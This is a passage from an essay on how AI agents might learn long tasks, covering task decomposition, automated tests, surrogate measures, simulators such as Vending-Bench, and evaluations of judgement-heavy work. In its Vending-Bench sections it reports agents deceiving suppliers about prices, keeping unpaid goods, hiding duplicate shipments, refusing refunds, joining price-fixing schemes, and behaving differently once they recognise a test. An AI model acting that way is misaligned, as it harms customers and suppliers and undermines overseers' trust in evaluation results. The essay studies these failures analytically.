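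The experiments test little besides whether skills carry over to tasks with more steps. In *h1* and *R-HORIZON*, the model can read every problem at the start, and the goal never changes. In the table jobs, the software rejects most wrong actions and leaves the tables as they were, so the agent can try again. *KLong* comes closest to real project work because the agent has to decide how to use a limited number of hours, but the paper and the rubric stay fixed, and nobody reacts to what the agent does.

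Theory also gives a reason to treat short-task and long-task skill separately. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies whether agents that practise reaching nearby goals can then reach distant ones. This is easiest when the best move towards a distant goal is also the best move towards some nearer point on the way. Someone crossing a city on foot, for example, can treat the trip as a series of short walks. But an agent that had practised only month-long goals would learn to sign a three-year lease if that were the best way to open a shop next month, even if the lease made it harder to stay in business for two years.

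Developers can put some of these difficulties into short tasks. A simulated client can change the requirements five minutes into a ten-minute job, and a training environment can make the third of ten steps impossible to undo. Agents could then practise replanning and caution thousands of times. The experiments on chained problems suggest that training should also include some longer tasks, because skills helped less when the test was much longer than anything in training.

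Consequences that take years to appear are harder to include in a short task. Patel asks whether an agent trained only on checkable tasks could have advised Lyndon Johnson on winning his 1948 Senate race, or built SpaceX from $100 million in 2002, and calls it an open question. An agent can learn from a short task to ask what a lease would cost if sales fell, but not how often sales do fall in the third year. It would have to learn that from pretraining, records of other shops or a realistic simulation.

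## Splitting long tasks into parts that can be checked

A project that takes one person a year contains about 2,000 hours of work. If a developer could divide it into a tree of smaller tasks, each taking about an hour and ending in a check, the project would produce about 2,000 results along the way instead of one at the end. Feedback would no longer be scarce, and agents could practise each kind of task separately.

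Herbert Simon explained the advantage of such divisions in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with the example of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, so he loses the whole unfinished watch at each call. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of those units, so a call destroys only the group he is putting together.

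Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus then finishes about one in 23,000 of the watches he starts, while Hora completes nine in ten of his small groups of parts. On average, Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts for each finished watch, and Hora about 1,200. Simon's rougher calculation gave a gap twice as large.

Another of Simon's examples is closer to the problem of feedback. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 attempts.

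The clicks help so much because the right setting for one dial doesn't depend on the others. Few real systems separate that cleanly, so Simon defined a weaker property, near-decomposability, in which each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only in aggregate. Simon's example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. All the cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, regardless of the temperature in other rooms, but the rooms take days to even out.

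Simon thought that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have this property, but that it is common in nature and in organisations. A product launch has it to some extent, because a designer can work on the packaging for a week knowing little more than the target price. Over a year, though, the price, packaging and advertising together shape what shoppers think of the product, and an hour-long check on the packaging would miss most of that combined effect.

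### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested MAKER, a system that splits a task into the smallest possible parts. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone became unreliable beyond five or six disks, or about 60 moves. MAKER made every move correctly with 20 disks, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model.

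MAKER treats each move as a separate task. A fresh call to the model receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The call doesn't include any moves before the previous one, so they can't distract the model.

MAKER then corrects errors by voting. It samples answers for each move until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. If each sample is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong samples agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of choosing the right move is

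P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion. The chance of making a million moves without a mistake is then about 99.9%.

Voting adds little to the cost of longer tasks. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. At the same error rate, a 95% chance of finishing requires a lead of two votes for a thousand steps and three for a million. A task 1,000 times longer therefore costs about 1,500 times as much. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each call. An answer is useful only if every move in it is right, so small subtasks help MAKER for the same reason that small groups of parts help Hora.

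In the full run, MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding suspect answers helped mainly because it made the first two samples less likely to get the same move wrong, and voting can't fix a mistake that most samples share. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Voting may not work as well on ordinary projects, because agents tend to fail the same tasks every time. It can correct an occasional mistake, but not one that every copy of an agent makes, such as recommending the same bad price for a new product.

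Meyerson and colleagues also gave MAKER a lot of help in advance. They decided what counted as a step and put the complete strategy into every prompt. They knew the correct answer to each move, so they could measure error rates beforehand and use them to choose the model and the size of the lead. They describe the experiment as a test of executing a plan, not of the insight needed to devise one. In a preliminary experiment, agents proposed and voted on ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising results. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no such split, or none that anyone could feasibly find.

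### A compiler built from failing tests

A vote shows only that the samples agree. Chen and colleagues report that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside evidence, so an external check is worth more. In software projects, automated tests of each part can provide one.

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a large project of this kind in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Sixteen agents wrote one from scratch in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler was 100,000 lines long, could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passed 99% of most standard compiler test suites.

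No agent managed the others. Each one picked the next obvious problem, claimed it by writing a note in a shared folder, fixed it and merged the change. Each failing test was in effect a small task with a quick result, which divided up the project. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and the $20,000 doesn't include that work. He warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Even good tests leave things out, and maintainers sometimes reject code that passes all of them.

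The arrangement broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because this was one huge task with a single result. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got round this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in that selection, and further tests could narrow it down. This turned one uninformative failure into many small ones, but only because a finished, trusted compiler already existed. A company launching a new product has no proven version of the same launch to supply the other parts.

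Some files worked separately but failed in pairs, and Carlini needed further tests to find those pairs. A project with 2,000 parts has about two million possible pairs, so nobody can test them all. Checking the parts separately is enough only if the project is nearly decomposable, meaning that most parts barely affect each other.

Towards the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block changes that broke working code, but still could not fix several of the compiler's weaknesses. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison discusses a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, but compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation. He concluded that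 design and stewardship matter more once AI automates implementation.

Carlini used Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models would probably get further. The project is still well suited to being split into checkable parts, because people have spent decades specifying the C language and writing tests for compilers. An agent team building an unfamiliar product would first need someone to work out what the tests should be.

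### When the checker also tests the fit

Mathematical proof is the long task that comes closest to being checkable in every part. Proof assistants such as Lean use a small program to check that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. A thousand-step proof can therefore provide a thousand reliable checks within minutes.

The checker also tests how the parts fit together. An agent can state an intermediate result, called a lemma, and leave its proof blank. The checker can then confirm that the main theorem follows if the lemma is true. Agents can prove the lemmas separately, and once every blank is filled, the whole proof is correct. Two proved lemmas can't fail when combined the way Carlini's files did.

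AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2024 models could barely solve problems from school competitions. By autumn 2026 AI had produced hundreds of important results and solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. We would expect this progress if reliable checks remove the bottleneck. But we can't tell from these results how much checking individual steps contributed, because a model can also write a proof in ordinary prose and a grader can score it as a whole.

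Even in mathematics, a proof checker does little to help an agent decide how to split a problem. It can confirm that a theorem would follow from a lemma, but the lemma may be false, or as hard to prove as the theorem. The agent finds this out only by trying to prove the lemma, which wastes computing power if the split was poor. In a product launch, a poor split may waste a year.

### Early measurements in place of late results

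Some parts of a project have no reliable quick check. For example, no test in the first month can establish whether shoppers will still be buying a product two years later, though a proxy such as early repeat purchases may predict it.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out when this works. Suppose a company tries two prices in different shops, wants to know their effect on sales over two years, and has records of earlier launches. Three conditions have to hold:

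1. The shops charging each price are comparable, for instance because the company assigned the prices at random.
2. The price affects two-year sales only through the early measurements. If a discount also teaches shoppers to wait for the next one, and the early figures don't show it, this condition fails.
3. Early measurements predict later sales in the same way for the new launch as for the earlier ones.

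The company can then combine several early measurements into a surrogate index, the long-term result that past records would lead it to expect:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the late result, S is the early measurements, and X is what the company knew about each shop beforehand. The estimated effect of the price is the difference in the average index between the two groups of shops.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. Researchers had assigned people to the programme at random and followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the later results from one county, Riverside. They used records from three other counties to build an index that predicted employment over the full nine years from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, then applied it to Riverside's early results.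 The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the early effect on employment will last.

| Early results used | Early effect assumed to last | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Much of its early benefit faded, so the simple method's estimate after 18 months was more than 80% too high. The index's estimate at that point was nearly right, seven and a half years before the final results.

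The success is more impressive because Riverside urged people to take any job, while the other counties put more emphasis on training. But Athey and colleagues needed nine-year records of 13,725 people in those other counties to build the index. A surrogate index can help a new project avoid a long wait only if enough similar projects have already finished.

Developers would also want to use surrogates to train agents, which means choosing actions as well as estimating effects. The 2020 study *Targeting for long-term outcomes* offers some encouragement. It compared rules for deciding which customers to target, and a rule that aimed to raise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that learning from a surrogate index gave results similar to learning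 from the true long-term outcome, although the comparison had little statistical power.

Surrogates can fail even when the early measurements capture all of the action's effects. People with more free time may use a website more both this month and next year, so early use will predict later use even if increasing early use does little to increase later use. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), hidden causes of this kind lead to overestimates. They can also make a harmful action look helpful, which is called the surrogate paradox.

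Facebook removed some quality controls, including a penalty for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of experts from 15 online platforms, who thought such reversals were rare. The exceptions they named include changes to content quality and some pricing experiments. The experts also warned that simple early measures can be poor guides for new products, so these measures may mislead an agent running a launch.

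A surrogate that is usually right about the changes it favours can still miss many good ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares decisions based on a surrogate index with those Netflix would have made after two months. When the index favoured a change, the two-month results also favoured it 79% of the time. But the index identified only 65% of the changes that the two-month results favoured. A company could make up for the missed changes by running about 50% more tests, which is often worthwhile when each test takes two weeks instead of two months. Even two months, though, is very short compared with the life of a product.

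The greatest danger in training is that an agent learns to raise the surrogate without improving the final result. One expert gave the example of a company that knows people active after seven days tend to stay active after 60. If it starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, the early figure rises and stops predicting the later one. An agent practising against the same measure thousands of times would have many chances to find such tricks, much as it can exploit process rewards.

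Sigerson and colleagues conclude that companies must run at least some experiments for the full period to validate a surrogate, but that even a few are very valuable. A developer might therefore train an agent on first-month results and let a few launches run for two years as a check. This would require far less long-term feedback than training on two-year results directly, although the developer would have to repeat the check as agents found new ways to raise the surrogate.

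### Errors in the plan

Whoever divides up a project can also make mistakes that checking the parts won't catch. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In most of the runs, the error that led to the failure occurred early, typically 18% of the way through. In ten runs, the manager agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the task, so the team could have done every step correctly and still answered the wrong question.

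In 56 runs, the error was in the plan, the description of the task or the rule for when to stop. Restarting the agents from an earlier saved state would not have helped, because they would have followed the same faulty instructions again. Newman's experience at Scalyr suggests that people often improve a plan by noticing a pattern across many problems, which an agent assigned to just one of them would not see.

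The study also found that feedback was often available but unused. In 68 of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed, but they acted on it in only seven of them. Wang and colleagues judge that an independent reviewer reading this evidence could have caught the error in about three-quarters of all the runs, but they didn't rerun the tasks with a reviewer. An AI model labelled the errors. Nobody has yet measured how well its labels agree with those of human readers, though in 59% of the runs that already had a human label, it placed the error within one step of that label. Most of the runs were short, and the study included no successful ones, so its figures may not apply to months-long projects.

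The goal has to be chosen before any plan is made, and no check on a subtask can test that choice. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful mathematical questions, even though they are starting to automate proof. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. They could because mathematicians had already chosen the problem and stated it precisely. A company deciding which product to launch has no problem already chosen for it, and may learn only from the launch whether it chose well.

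## Practising long tasks in simulation

If a company could simulate its product launch accurately, it could compare prices and packaging before any real shopper saw them. An agent could also practise launches in the simulation almost as freely as it practises fixing bugs. A simulated year could take minutes, and an agent that ruined the launch in month three could restart from a copy saved in month two.

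Restarting also helps with credit assignment, because the developer can try different choices from the same point. Suppose the developer saves the simulation just before the agent sets the price, then runs 400 launches with a low price and 400 with a high one. If 60% of the first group succeed and 35% of the second, the low price raises the success rate by about 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. This experiment directly measures a difference that value functions and hindsight methods have to estimate. The result applies to the real launch only if simulated shoppers respond to prices the way real ones do.

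### Thousands of years of a video game

This approach predates today's language-model agents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned a video game by playing against itself. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters each try to destroy a building in the other's base. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game, while a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves.

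The system trained for 180 days on about 2 million frames of play every two seconds. At the game's 30 frames per second, that is more than 16,000 years of play, or nearly 200 million games. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. These games used only 17 of the 117 characters, and some of the system's decisions, such as what to buy, followed hand-written rules.

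Even with so much practice, the developers rewarded the system for things like collecting resources as well as for winning, and found these extra rewards important for successful training. At first the system learned only from finished games. By the time a game ended, its data could be several hours old and thousands of updates out of date, and the resulting changes were often useless or harmful. The final system learned from about half a minute of play at a time, using a value function to estimate how the rest of the game would go.

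The discount factor γ determined how far ahead the system looked. Berner and colleagues measure this as

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. A γ of 0.9993 gives about three minutes. When they continued training with windows of 6 to 12 minutes, the agent won more often, so it could learn from consequences that appeared thousands of decisions later.

OpenAI Five trained in the game itself, so it learned under the same rules it faced in real matches. Berner and colleagues suggest that the same methods could master any continuous contest between two opposing teams that developers can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies, but few of the jobs companies want to give agents fit that description.

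### Copies of websites

For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent is a working copy of the software people use in their jobs. WebArena, for example, contains running copies of an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. An agent can delete products from the shop without harming anyone.

Working copies can still be awkward to train on. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) could run only four WebArena sessions at a time. They had to restart the servers by hand after each pass through the tasks, and the benchmark's grader scored some attempts incorrectly.

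Agents are nevertheless getting better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This fits Patel's prediction that progress would speed up once developers had good copies to practise on, though the scores don't show how much such practice contributed.

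### Language models that play the environment

Chen, Zhao and colleagues avoided the servers by having a language model play the website. In their system, DreamGym, the agent might click on a jacket, and the model would describe the next page. The model reasons about what the action would cause, using the task, the steps so far and recordings of similar steps. It awards a point at the end if the agent has completed the task. It also generates variations on tasks that the agent completes about half the time, since these are the most informative.

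The table shows success rates for an agent with 8 billion parameters. "Original environment" means the benchmark that DreamGym imitates.

| Practice | Steps in the original environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment only | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then original | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

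On WebShop, an agent trained only in DreamGym scored nearly as well as one trained in the original environment, and a little training in the original afterwards raised its score by another 11 points. This extra gain was less consistent when the agent trained with PPO instead of GRPO.

The zero in the table doesn't count the recordings used to train DreamGym to imitate each environment. The WebShop recordings covered 3,600 attempts, or very roughly 36,000 steps. No company has thousands of step-by-step recordings of comparable product launches. WebShop and ALFWorld are also simulations with fixed rules, which makes them easier to imitate than a real shop or kitchen.

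Most attempts in these tests took only about ten steps, and errors in a simulator matter more as tasks get longer. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the difference between an agent's score in the simulator and its score in the original:

difference ≤ ε_R H + 2γ R_max ε_P H²

Here H is 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps the agent effectively looks ahead. The symbol ε_R is the largest error in any reward, ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, and R_max is the largest reward for a single step. The second term contains H² because an error can happen at any step and then affect every later step.

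The highest possible total score also grows with H, so the second term, as a share of that total, grows in proportion to H. If ε_P is 1%, the term is 18% of the maximum at ten steps and 98% at 50, where the guarantee is almost useless. This is the worst case, and real errors may partly cancel out. But a simulator accurate enough for a short task, such as buying a jacket, may be far too inaccurate for a long one, such as running the shop.

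A model that builds its own simulator could still learn from much less real experience. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, Patel gives the example of EfficientZero, a game-playing system. It would probably beat a human beginner after each had spent two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays out dozens of imagined games for each real step. Patel imagines language models similarly building a practice version of a customer's business, but calls this much more speculative because the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

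### A year with a vending machine

Simulated businesses test agents on tasks closer to a product launch. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to run. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the takings.

For each product, a language model sets a normal level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, charging 10% more than the reference price cuts sales by 20%. The program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

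Early agents often broke down during long runs. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the agent's context filled up.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a later, harder version of Vending-Bench that lasts a full simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. A run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, so the imaginary training budget of 10¹⁵ tokens would be enough for at least ten million simulated years.

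GPT-6 Astra has the highest published average, $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. A simulated year cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy, quoted by Epoch AI, is roughly $63,000, so the models have plenty of room to improve.

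*AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, reports that evaluators of simulated businesses also trace gains and losses to particular actions. The best agents on Vending-Bench 2 stayed active all year and found good prices by bargaining persistently or switching suppliers.

Some agents did well by cheating. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An agent trained to maximise its balance would tend to learn such tricks wherever the simulator didn't penalise them.

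According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology article, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled that the published paper on it gave each product an elasticity, a reference price and a normal level of sales. It suspected that failed suppliers and customer complaints were part of the test. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Recognising a simulation can therefore change an agent's behaviour without helping it win, which makes its results a poorer guide to what it would do in a real shop.

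### Learning the wrong lesson about customers

An agent can also learn a false lesson from a simulator while its score keeps rising. In one run of a multi-agent version of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, so winning didn't require refusing refunds.

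Suppose an agent practises running a shop with 1,000 regular customers, each of whom brings in $5 of profit a month. Every month 20 of them ask for a $10 refund. The simulator's builders assumed that customers keep coming whether or not they get their money back. In the real shop, customers who are refused never return. The table shows profit over the first year.

| Agent's policy | Simulated shop | Real shop |
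|---|---|---|
| Pay refunds | $57,600 | $57,600 |
| Refuse refunds | $60,000 | $53,400 |

Refusing refunds earns an extra $2,400 in the simulator but loses the real shop $4,200 overall, because the lost customers would have brought in $6,600. More practice in the simulator only makes the agent more confident in the wrong policy. A short trial in the real shop would not correct it either, since refusing refunds stays ahead for the first four months and falls behind only after the fifth.

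One remedy is to vary the assumptions the builders are unsure about. If refused customers leave in half the simulated shops and stay in the other half, refusing loses $900 on average, so the agent learns to pay. OpenAI Five's developers similarly prepared it for unfamiliar opponents by randomising parts of the game. But varying the assumptions protects an agent only against errors that somebody has thought of.

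### From simulated shops to real ones

Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in an office to see how the simulated vending results carried over to a real business. Futurism describes a later trial at a newspaper, in which an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Reporters also talked it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The simulated customers in the original Vending-Bench respond to prices and variety but can't trick the agent.

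Newer models have also struggled in the real world. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales but lost an average of about $203.

These results don't show how well skills from Vending-Bench transfer, because inventing a business is a different task from running a vending machine. The test also lasted only 77 hours, and few new companies make a profit in their first three days (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). A fairer test would take months or years, and simulation is meant to avoid that delay.

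### Can a simulator keep up with the world?

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, doubt that simulation can replace real experience. In the Sequoia Capital interview, they argue for their "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. They conclude that an agent has to keep updating its approximate picture of the world, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

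The hypothesis is a convincing reason not to expect a complete simulator, but an incomplete one can still be useful. DreamGym leaves out most of the code behind a web page, and agents still learned from it. A simulator needs to include the details that would change the right decision, such as whether customers refused by the shop come back. It can probably leave out the colour of the shop's walls.

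Millidge has a more specific worry, that a gap between training environments and reality will persist, but considers this unlikely. In the discussion with Patel, Millidge compared it with earlier cases in which AI mastered a hard problem, such as chess, and the world changed less than people expected. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed that this could happen and added that progress might keep stalling wherever models have poor judgement or can't check their own work.

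Robotics researchers face the same gap between simulation and reality. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder argues that robots trained by imitation will remain unreliable, and that people can't keep correcting them by hand on every new task. He expects the winning method to be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", which means building a conventional simulator from the real setting, training the robot in it, and then returning the robot to the real setting.

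Each real-world test gives developers a chance to find and fix the simulator's mistakes. This works well for a robot, because a dropped cup reveals an error within seconds. An error in a simulated market might take a year of real sales to show up, and by then shoppers' behaviour may have changed. Correcting the simulator takes far fewer real attempts than training the agent on real launches, but each attempt still takes just as long.

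### Which tasks simulate well

Software and games are the easiest settings to simulate, because developers can run the real program. Much of logistics is also suitable. A delivery company can measure distances, loading times and warehouse capacity thousands of times, and the distances don't change when an agent plans a route. Customer demand is harder to predict, but past orders help as long as buying habits stay similar.

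Markets are harder to simulate because other people respond to what the agent does. A trading strategy that would have made money last year may stop working once rivals notice it, and the records can't show how they would have reacted. Developers can fill a simulated market with other AI agents, as in the multi-agent version of Vending-Bench, but the market's behaviour then depends on which models they choose. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. An agent could therefore learn opposite lessons about its competitors depending on which version it practised against.

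Elections have the same problem, and there are far fewer results to check the simulated voters against. A campaign can rehearse a debate many times, but it can't rerun the last election with a different message to see whether the simulation would have predicted the result.

In science, the usefulness of simulation depends on whether the experiment tests the theory or only applies it. A simulator based on well-tested physics can show how a new bridge would bend, even if nobody has built one like it. But if researchers want to know whether a theory is wrong, they can't find out from a simulator built on it. An agent can practise designing the experiment and analysing the data, but the result has to come from the laboratory.

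## Work whose results are slow or hard to judge

If scarce feedback is what limits agents, they should lag furthest behind people where results are slow, unclear or expensive, even on short tasks. For example, an agent might be able to do a day's programming but still be poor at choosing between two job candidates.

Evaluators have mostly avoided such work because tasks that a program can score are cheaper to run. But in 2026, METR and several AI companies published results on work that people have to judge.

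### METR's judgement tasks

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that, on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement, two of which Newsroom America describes, drawing on MIT Technology Review.

METR's researchers scored models' designs for new AI evaluations and considered none of them useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America doesn't explain what the bar is. Both findings can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running.

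In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This fits the prediction well, because judging an argument is short work, but no program can look up the right score. METR used a similar test, a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated, in its September 2026 evaluation of Opus 5.5. When human ratings are the standard, a model can lose points for disagreeing with the raters even if its reasoning is sound.

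In its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR saw a related weakness in longer work. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Practice on graded tasks probably does little to teach models to make these choices, because the definition of success is set in advance.

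METR's conclusions about newer models are also strongest for tasks that a program can check. In November METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Researchers need reliable scores to measure progress, and developers also need them to train models.

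### Research that OpenAI's staff delegate

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how agents do on jobs the company's own researchers give them. The table shows OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished without anyone stepping in, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time the job would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
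|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of jobs changed over these months, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. A researcher who saw agents botch one kind of job in March had probably stopped delegating it by October. The changing mix could also have hidden progress, if staff gave better agents harder jobs of the same length.

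Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Inference code is fairly easy to check, since a program can test whether it gives the right output and measure how fast it runs. The failures therefore fit the prediction poorly and suggest that quick checks don't make every difficult job manageable.

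The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers' advantage in ideas would last.

In September, an earlier OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were still failing about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour jobs that staff delegated. Both can be true if many everyday jobs are much less well defined than the tasks OpenAI meant for the intern.

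### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

The writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam converted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, into METR time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by the index were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, even when comparing the same models. The corresponding ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114.

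Naam estimated that the best model from any company on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so those were about 12 and 9 minutes.

The success rates in the table allow a rough check. Suppose the two groups of jobs take 3 hours and 6 hours on average, and success falls with length along the same kind of curve that METR uses. The results are:

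| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The October figure of 17 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The calculation also shows why Naam could find such slow progress inside OpenAI. The 80% horizon hardly moved, while the 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest measurements. However, a curve based on only two success rates is uncertain, and both 80% horizons are far shorter than the jobs used to calculate them.

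One of the three objections Naam responds to is that ECI may be the wrong index for this purpose. The estimate of 26.7 hours does look high for an 80% horizon, since METR's figure of 27 hours two months later was for a 50% horizon. If 80% horizons are still between a tenth and a fifth as long as 50% horizons, the best model's 80% horizon would be roughly three to five hours, and Naam's ratio of 133 would fall to between about 13 and 27. But METR used new and harder tasks, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable.

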